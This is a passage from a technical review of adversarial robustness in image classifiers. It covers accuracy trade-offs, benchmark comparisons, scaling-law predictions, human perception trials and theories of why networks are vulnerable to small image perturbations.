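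A higher figure from June 2026 should be read with the same caution. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with a rule that picks the class whose typical features are closest to the image's. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The rule computes the typical features partly from other images in the same batch, using the old layer's guesses, so a small change to an image can change those features abruptly. Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradient, and therefore tested the defence by attacking smoother substitutes for it and then adding an attack that doesn't use gradients. That is the right approach, but no outside group has yet confirmed the figure with its own attack. The unmodified network's robust accuracy was also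 0.4 points higher under Wang's attacks than on RobustBench.

### How far robust models fall short: VanillaBench

A clean accuracy of 93.7% is hard to interpret without knowing what an undefended model would score. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* provides that comparison for all four RobustBench leaderboards.

Bunzel took the undefended scores from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and calculated the best, the median and the median of the top ten for each dataset. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best score available in the year it appeared. The result hardly differs from using the all-time best, because undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.4% in 2019. Finally, Bunzel looked up the ordinary accuracy of each robust model's architecture. Only 90 of the 184 matches are exact. The other 94 use a related network, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place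 of the larger WideResNet-70-16.

The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

| Leaderboard | Robust models | Best undefended accuracy | Gap to the best | Gap to the same or a related architecture | Gap to the exact same architecture | Gap to the best, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
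| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |

The averages over all models reflect the leaderboard's history more than what is possible now. The CIFAR-10 list includes a small network with a proof of robustness and 44.7% clean accuracy, and four entries with less than 2% accuracy under attack. The ten most robust models are a better guide, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they lose half as much accuracy as the average entry. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, even the ten most robust models lose 21 points.

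Much of the gap to the best model has nothing to do with robustness. The 99.50% for CIFAR-10 comes from a very large vision transformer first trained on about 300 million other labelled images. Papers with Code seems to have counted it among the models without extra data, since Bunzel's best score is the same with and without that restriction, and Bunzel warns that this label is imperfect. Robust models trained on 50,000 photographs, or on synthetic images derived from them, would fall short of this score even if robustness did not reduce accuracy.

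The architecture comparison removes some of that unfairness but adds noise. For an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses the 96.0% accuracy from the architecture's original paper, whereas the ordinarily trained copy on RobustBench has 94.8%. Two robust models beat their matched baselines, both by about 0.4 percentage points. One, on the L2 leaderboard, has only an approximate match. The other, on ImageNet, has an exact match, but for many ImageNet architectures Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes, which later recipes have improved on.

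Wu and colleagues' transformer isn't in VanillaBench. Its clean accuracy of 95.8% is 3.7 points below that of the best undefended model, a smaller gap than for any of the 98 entries at 8/255. An undefended WideResNet achieved about the same accuracy in 2016. On CIFAR-100, their network has 82.5% clean and 44.1% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is still nearly 14 points below that of the best undefended model.

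### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

The leaderboard entries that lose the least clean accuracy at 8/255 combine two networks. In MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, an ordinary network and a robust one both look at the image, and the system averages their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

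The robust network's weight, α, is above one half, so the ordinary network can't change the answer when the robust network is confident. For example, suppose α is 0.6. On an attacked picture of a cat, the ordinary network might give dog 100%, while the robust network gives cat 90% and dog 5%. The mixture then gives cat 54% and dog 43%, which is the right answer. On a clean but difficult picture of a cat, the robust network might give dog 50% and cat 40%, while the ordinary network gives cat 99%. The mixture then gives cat 64%, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake.

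The scheme fails when the robust network classifies an attacked image correctly but with low confidence, because the fooled network then determines the combined prediction. MixedNUTS reduces this problem by transforming the robust network's scores before combining them with the other network's. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and the transformation widens that difference. The transformation has only a few adjustable parameters, so neither network needs retraining.

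On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of the best single networks of 2023, and its robust accuracy is about one point lower. The trade-off is far better on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists it at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the top single network. The robust figures come from an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which matters for a system that combines classifiers.

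(Bunzel names MixedNUTS as the entry closest to the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points behind. The figure actually matches Adaptive Smoothing, an earlier mixture with 95.23% clean accuracy. MixedNUTS is 4.31 points behind.)

A user has to run two networks, and the ordinary one was trained on extra data, which explains part of the improvement. Still, the CIFAR-100 result shows that clean accuracy could be several points higher than the top single network's without any loss of robustness.

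### Changing what the network learns from attacked images

Several recent methods try to reduce the trade-off by changing the training objective. Their developers usually exclude extra and synthetic images to keep comparisons fair. Progress under that rule has been slow. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that robust accuracy has risen about one percentage point a year since 2018, and that clean accuracy is typically more than ten points lower than with ordinary training.

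The paper that proposes DUCAT compared four networks, each trained with a different method. On more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, an attack fooled either all four networks or none, and attacks on up to 40% of the images always succeeded. The paper concludes that requiring a network to put every attacked cat in the same class as clean cats is too demanding. DUCAT instead gives the network twenty outputs for ten classes, so that difficult attacked cats can go to a second "cat" output, which the system then converts back to "cat". The paper reports higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A fair test has to attack the two cat outputs together, because moving an image from one to the other doesn't change the final answer. The overlap between the four networks may also have a simpler explanation, which is that some photographs are harder than others for any network.

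Wang and Liu measured how much attacks change a network's scores. In an adversarially trained network, successful attacks had changed the scores less than failed ones. They infer that the network has learned too strongly to ignore changes to the images on which attacks succeed, and that the attacks succeed because the decision boundary is in the wrong place. Their method, RPAT, therefore trains the network so that its scores change steadily as an image moves from its clean to its attacked version, with half the change occurring by the halfway point. The inference is open to doubt because images already near the boundary need only a small change in scores to cross it, however well the network has learned them.

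*Robust Alignment* ran a more direct experiment on training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images badly damaged robustness. The resulting method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It also blends two attacked versions of a picture and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

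Both papers started from the same baseline on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 (a small standard network) with PGD training, and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| PGD training with RPAT | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

RPAT and RAAT improve both clean and robust accuracy, whereas TRADES improves one but lowers the other. But the gains are only about a point and aren't consistent. Adding RPAT to another method, MART, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robustness by 0.3 points. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that RAAT had slightly lower clean accuracy than PGD training and half a point more robustness. Other recent add-ons also increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. The method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness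 via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raises a ResNet-18's accuracy against a group of standard attacks by 5 points and modestly lowers its clean accuracy.

Additional training data has a much larger effect than any of this. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy on RobustBench, while *Robust Alignment* reports 87.5% and 51.8% for RAAT on the same architecture without the synthetic images.

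### ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes far more computation, because the images are larger and every training step includes several attack steps. Researchers therefore simplify the training, sometimes with unexpected results. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained transformers against a single-step attack. The largest model had 52.2% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, compared with 51.5% for the medium one, but only 43.8% against AutoAttack. Training it against two steps instead of one raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%.

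The paper also reports training the same three transformers without attacks, which gives a cleaner comparison than VanillaBench's published baselines. These versions reached 80.4% to 82.7% clean accuracy, about ten points more than the robust versions.

Some of the accuracy lost in early ImageNet work was due to poor training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) changed the training recipe for one transformer and raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%. A stronger transformer gained only about one percentage point on each measure from the same changes.

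According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models has since risen from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The best undefended accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap shrank from 25 points to under 14. The model ranked highest under AutoAttack has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, but it uses MeanSparse, and given the CIFAR results, its robust accuracy needs a stronger test.

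### A law or a failing of present methods?

Since 2017, clean accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 9 points and robust accuracy by 31. The trade-off seen in 2017 was therefore not a fixed limit, and most of the early gap came from shortcomings in the methods. The remaining gap may have the same cause, but a leaderboard lists only existing models, so it can't show what a better method would achieve.

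The RobustBench leaderboard is also a biased sample. It ranks models by robust accuracy, so developers who want a high place have reason to sacrifice clean accuracy for small gains in robustness. The mixed networks and Wu and colleagues' test of β both suggest that some entries lost more clean accuracy than necessary.

However, differences in data and network size can't explain the whole gap. Carmon and colleagues' robust network was almost seven points less accurate on clean images than a network trained ordinarily on the same expanded dataset. The ImageNet transformers lost ten points with their architecture and dataset held fixed. These controlled comparisons are better evidence of a real loss in accuracy than any ranking, but they measure only the loss from current methods of adversarial training. Either a trade-off of the kind Tsipras and colleagues proved or a training method that discards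 information it could have kept would produce this pattern.

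## Scaling laws and human trials: whether there is a ceiling

Researchers use scaling laws to try to predict what adversarial training could achieve with more computation. They train many networks of different sizes, fit a formula to the losses, and extend it to networks too expensive to train. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about the score they estimated for people.

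### A formula for the loss

The team trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images each. The images had seven levels of quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A perfect generator would score 0, and the team's image sets scored from 35.5 to 1.65. The experiments covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

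For a network with N parameters, trained on D images with an FID of F, their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

L is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it penalizes both wrong answers on clean images and changes of answer under attack. The first term is the loss due to having a finite network, and the second is the loss due to having finite data. Doubling N or D shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is a floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Lower-quality images raise the floor and make additional images less useful. With 267 million parameters and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, so the floor makes up about three quarters of the loss.

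The formula predicted the losses well on two datasets that the team had left out of the fit. It failed on the worst images, so they also fitted a more complicated formula that covers every dataset.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each training step takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, mostly because of the ten attack steps. To minimise the loss for a given number of operations, a trainer should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, that means roughly 9 times the parameters and 11 times the images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.6% robust accuracy against the older network's 70.7%. With more computation, the same approach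 produced the team's 74% record.

### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies by fitting a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, where L is the loss. With perfect images, the main formula's loss floor of 0.48 corresponds to 90% robust accuracy, and the more complicated formula's floor of 0.52 corresponds to 87%. With images from one of their better generators (FID 1.76), the main formula's floor is 0.56, or 84%. If that is right, no amount of computation would take this method past 84% until image generators improve.

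Even with unlimited perfect images, they estimated that reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Under the recipe, the model would need about 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images.

That is about four billion times the computation of the largest run used to fit the formula. The formula passed one test outside its range. It gives about 74% for the record network, within about a point of the actual result, but that run was only six times larger than any in the grid.

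The floor is also partly an assumption. The team separately fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For 10^25 operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56. The main formula predicts 0.61. On the straight line, a loss of 0.50 corresponds to 88% accuracy and a loss of 0.61 to 80%. The line gives 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the true relation must bend somewhere. If it bends before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower than 90%.

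An earlier, smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), found a scaling law with no ceiling. Across the 320 CIFAR-10 networks it trained, the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Near the current record, ten times the computation would add about 1.7 percentage points under this law, compared with 2.4 under the main formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. Both laws predict slow progress, and existing training runs cannot show whether it ever stops.

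### People shown the attacked images

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled each of these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. They averaged 64% on the attacked images, 25% less than on the clean ones. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images and got them all right, they would have scored 90.5% overall.

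The team called an image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had added features of another object, such as a bird or a deer. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

These figures are rough because they come from only three colleagues, who also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. Those errors account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. The 90.5% also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack used the network's gradients. Someone who could compute the gradients of a person's visual system would probably find images that fool people more often. The match with the predicted plateau could easily be a coincidence.

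The existence of invalid images is much better supported than their exact number. In another example, from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), the model classified an attacked picture of a house as a road, and human observers also saw a road. The attack stayed within the same budget of 8/255. People can also notice changes of this size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 people to spot attacked images and gave them one at 8/255 as an example of heavy alteration.

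Invalid images make 100% on the benchmark the wrong goal. If an attack turns a horse into something that people see as a dog, but the benchmark still labels it a horse, a model that sees exactly as people do would be marked wrong, so a model could score 100% only by disagreeing with people. A model could still resist all adversarial examples even if it were marked wrong on every invalid image.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points. So the invalid images lower the highest score worth aiming for, but they do not explain why networks do worse than people.

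They also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument, which relies on the classes being well separated. An altered horse can look like a dog without being close to any dog in the dataset, so the classes as people see them can be much closer together than they are in the dataset.

### Trials of human vision

Three experiments tested how robust people are. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues gave people a fraction of a second to classify attacked images (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues let participants look for as long as they liked (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared images made to fool ordinary networks with images made to fool adversarially trained ones (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*,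 2023).

| Trial | People | Viewing time | Largest change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 to 71 ms, then a scrambled pattern | 32/255, L-infinity | More errors than with the same change flipped upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 per experiment | Unlimited | 2/255 to 16/255, L-infinity | 52% of choices followed the attack at 2/255, against 50% by chance |
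| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | 119 in the whole study | 200 ms | 30, L2 | Hardly any change in answers |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robust network | 119 in the whole study | 200 ms | 30, L2 | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original |

In the first trial, people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. In a version without a time limit, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of trials, against 8.9% for the control. The attack may simply have covered up useful details. Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with enough time were generally not fooled.

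In the experiments without a time limit, people saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. At 2/255, their choices matched the attack's intended answer 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not targeted. When people were asked to identify a picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. They evidently register these changes but rarely misidentify a picture because of them.

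Forced-choice tests can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that much of the agreement in earlier work came from participants making educated guesses, using superficial features such as colour and the few answers available. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

Gaziv and colleagues asked participants to choose among nine kinds of animal. When the attack on a robust network aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, far more than the 11% expected from guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result.

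Attacks on robust networks may affect people so much more than attacks on ordinary networks because they have to alter edges, textures and shapes, which people also use. An ordinary network reacts to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, so an attacker can fool it with those. Adversarial training makes the network ignore many of them. This explanation fits the results, but a larger training budget did not always increase the effect. Images from a network trained with an L2 budget of 10 affected people less than images from one trained with a budget of 3.

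The changes were large by benchmark standards. An L2 length of 30 amounts to about 20/255 per value, while the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1. The trial therefore does not show that people are fooled within that budget. Whether they were fooled at all is also debatable. If careful observers agree that a picture now shows a bird, "bird" is arguably the correct answer, and the image is invalid rather than adversarial.

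Robust networks do not generally classify images as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust ImageNet networks classified differently, and had ten people judge each picture. The four networks involved matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces an average near 50%, because whenever one network of a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Higher robust accuracy did not bring closer agreement. These pictures lie far outside any perturbation budget around a photograph, so adversarial training does little to teach the networks how to classify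 them.

### Whether the plateau belongs to the method

In the main formula, imperfect synthetic images account for 6 of the 16 points between an 84% plateau and a perfect score. Some of the rest may come from adversarial training itself. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack used in training can also produce invalid images, including a horse that looked partly like a dog. The network still had to learn to call it a horse. If such cases are common, they would teach the network to ignore real differences between the classes, which could lower clean accuracy too. The team did not measure how common they are.

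Newer training methods suggest that the curve can move. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal in addition to its images. It reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with gains across datasets of up to 50 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues' transformer beats the 2024 record network by 1.3 points in robust accuracy and 2 points in clean accuracy.

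Scaling has gone further on ImageNet, where real photographs are plentiful. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a billion-parameter network, trained on a billion images, that reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about nine points above the top RobustBench entry. Nobody has fitted a comparable scaling law with an error floor to ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 plateau may not carry over.

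More recent scaling studies mostly measure other kinds of robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all trained without attacks, on images with visible changes such as geometric masks and artistic styles. Attack success rates were about 13 percentage points lower for models ten times larger and about 3 points lower for models trained on ten times more data. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy on masked images at every level of difficulty. The masks are a weaker attack than AutoAttack because they did not target a particular network's weaknesses, but the human results show that people can cope with large changes that leave the object recognisable.

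For language classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training needs to cut a strong attack's success rate to 10% while keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting level. On film reviews, the computation needed grew more slowly than model scale. Training against a weaker attack never reached the target at any model size. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that computation used when a model answers, which the CIFAR-10 law leaves out, can add robustness if training has prepared the model to use it.

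No CIFAR-10 result since 2024 is high enough to test the predicted ceiling. The best reaches 75%, nine points below even the lower plateau that the formula gives for current synthetic images.

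## Experiments on why networks are vulnerable

Whether a network must lose accuracy to become robust depends on why networks are vulnerable. If small changes to an input can disrupt the patterns that make a network accurate, a robust network must do without those patterns. If the vulnerability instead comes from how networks store what they learn, or from a shortage of data, larger networks or datasets could remove it.

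### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that indicate the class reliably but that a tiny change can reverse. They called these non-robust features. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label y, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst allowed change:

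$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second, like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn little else that was useful. For example, they took a picture of a cat, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, and labelled it "dog". To a person, the training set looks completely mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

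| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence. In that version every cat might be labeled "dog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary cats dogs and score worse than guessing. The network scored 43.7% because it learned from the attack's changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. In the random version, the attack may also have strengthened some visible features of the new class, but Gabriel Goh tested this and found that it could explain only a small part of the accuracy. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups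 that initially doubted the findings later replicated and extended them.

A second experiment removed the fragile patterns. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activations as the training image in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The adjusted picture keeps the features that this robust network uses, while its other features come from the unrelated picture and do not match the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the network trained on the resulting pictures had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

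If fragile patterns are the whole explanation, a robust model must give up whatever accuracy only they can provide. The experiments show that a network can classify many photographs using fragile patterns alone, but they do not measure how much accuracy it would lose without them. Sturdier patterns may carry most of the same information. Ilyas and colleagues themselves described a simple task where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is both robust and perfectly accurate.

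They also accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes. Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Those examples evidently exploited something peculiar to one network.

### Trade-off, limited capacity or too little data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for fragile patterns in a more concrete form. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on through all 3,072. They kept only some of these directions and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result. A 1-Lipschitz network's output can never change by more than its input does, which makes its robustness easy to certify.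 The L2 budget was 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| Last 2,560 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| First 16 and last 2,560 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 directions are so faint that a small attack can overwrite them, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from them alone. This supports Ilyas and colleagues. But an ordinary network loses only three points without these directions (second row), which suggests that a network can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. The test shows that a pattern can predict the class very well and still be mostly redundant. It does not measure the full loss of accuracy from robustness, because fragile patterns may also exist within the first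 512 directions, where combinations of pixels can still be faint.

Prach and Lampert compared three explanations for low robust accuracy: an unavoidable trade-off with clean accuracy, networks too limited to represent a robust classifier, and poor generalisation, meaning that robustness on the training images does not carry over to new ones. They favoured the third explanation and attributed the poor generalisation to a shortage of data.

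Their evidence that limited capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability is strong for datasets of current size. A 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an L2 budget of 1, seven times their usual budget, but it did much worse on the test images. They acknowledged that much larger datasets might need larger networks.

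To test the effect of data, they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation fixed. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. More computation on the same data helped much less. The gain per doubling would probably shrink with more data, because gains shrank when they added up to a million synthetic images without enlarging the networks. If each doubling kept adding 5 points, six or seven doublings, to roughly 4 million images, would raise certified accuracy from 62% to the ordinary network's 94%. Another group's more carefully designed network reached 78.1% with a million synthetic images.

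They also proved that a shortage of data can severely limit robustness. Their task resembles Nakkiran's second example: an arbitrary function of a string of bits determines the label, which is repeated in one faint extra number. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 bits, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. A learner that cannot rely on the faint number must guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all such functions, is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is trivial.

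The case against a trade-off is weaker. Prach and Lampert pointed to human vision, but people may not match the clean accuracy of the best networks. Robustly fitting the training images is not evidence against a trade-off either, because a large enough network could do the same on a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Prach and Lampert also trained one architecture with different settings of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness, and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy with 76.8% clean accuracy. No setting gave good results on both. This rules out the architecture as the reason for low clean accuracy, but a trade-off would produce the same pattern. For their explanation to hold, more data would have to weaken this pattern.

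### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks represent features internally. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), because then few overlapping features are active together.

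An attacker can activate many features that each overlap slightly with another feature's direction. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the network's reading for "dog" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the "dog" feature itself hasn't changed.

To test this, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Each feature appeared in anywhere from a tenth to all of the inputs. The sparser the features, the more of them the network packed into each dimension, and the more an attack could distort the reconstruction. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and in the networks they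 compared, it roughly halved the average overlap between features.

Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network trained on photographs, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used several versions of ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on these networks to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another plausible one is that adversarial training makes a network discard fine detail, and what remains may be easier to compress. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a single-step attack raised it only to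 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the experimenter always knows the correct answer. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so it can be recalculated after any change. A network compresses the input x into a shorter list h = Wx and scores each class c by multiplying h with a weight vector w_c. The most efficient L2 attack from class j to class k is then proportional to

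$$W^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

A perturbation along the difference between two classes' directions changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with that difference, even if that class is unrelated to either. The attacks that PGD found closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. The data contained no deceptive or especially faint patterns, so in this task the vulnerability came solely from packing more classes into the network than it had dimensions.

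The experiment also gives another reason why attacks transfer. Strong correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The account fits real images less closely. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer and attacked it on CIFAR-10. They measured how each attack changed the scores of the eight classes not involved in it, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the inserted layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in the last layer cannot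 be the only cause. Features in earlier layers might still overlap, which this test does not measure. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

On this account, a network must be larger to be robust without losing performance. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a network with enough dimensions kept its accuracy and was no longer vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis called the trade-off unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, because a robust network of a given size could represent fewer features. A larger robust network could represent as many features as a smaller vulnerable one, which agrees qualitatively with the law of robustness. But a larger network may use the extra capacity to represent more features, especially if they are sparse, so greater size alone may not make it robust.

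### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues attributed a network's vulnerability to the size of the region it assigns to each class. For a given class, they considered every possible image that the network places in that class with a probability above 0.9. Most of these images look like noise to a person. They sampled such images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until that probability passed 0.9, keeping each pixel value between 0 and 1.

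Their main measure of the region's dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The first measure equals 3,072 if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. The second estimates the dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. When the dimension is large and there are few samples, this estimate is only a lower bound.

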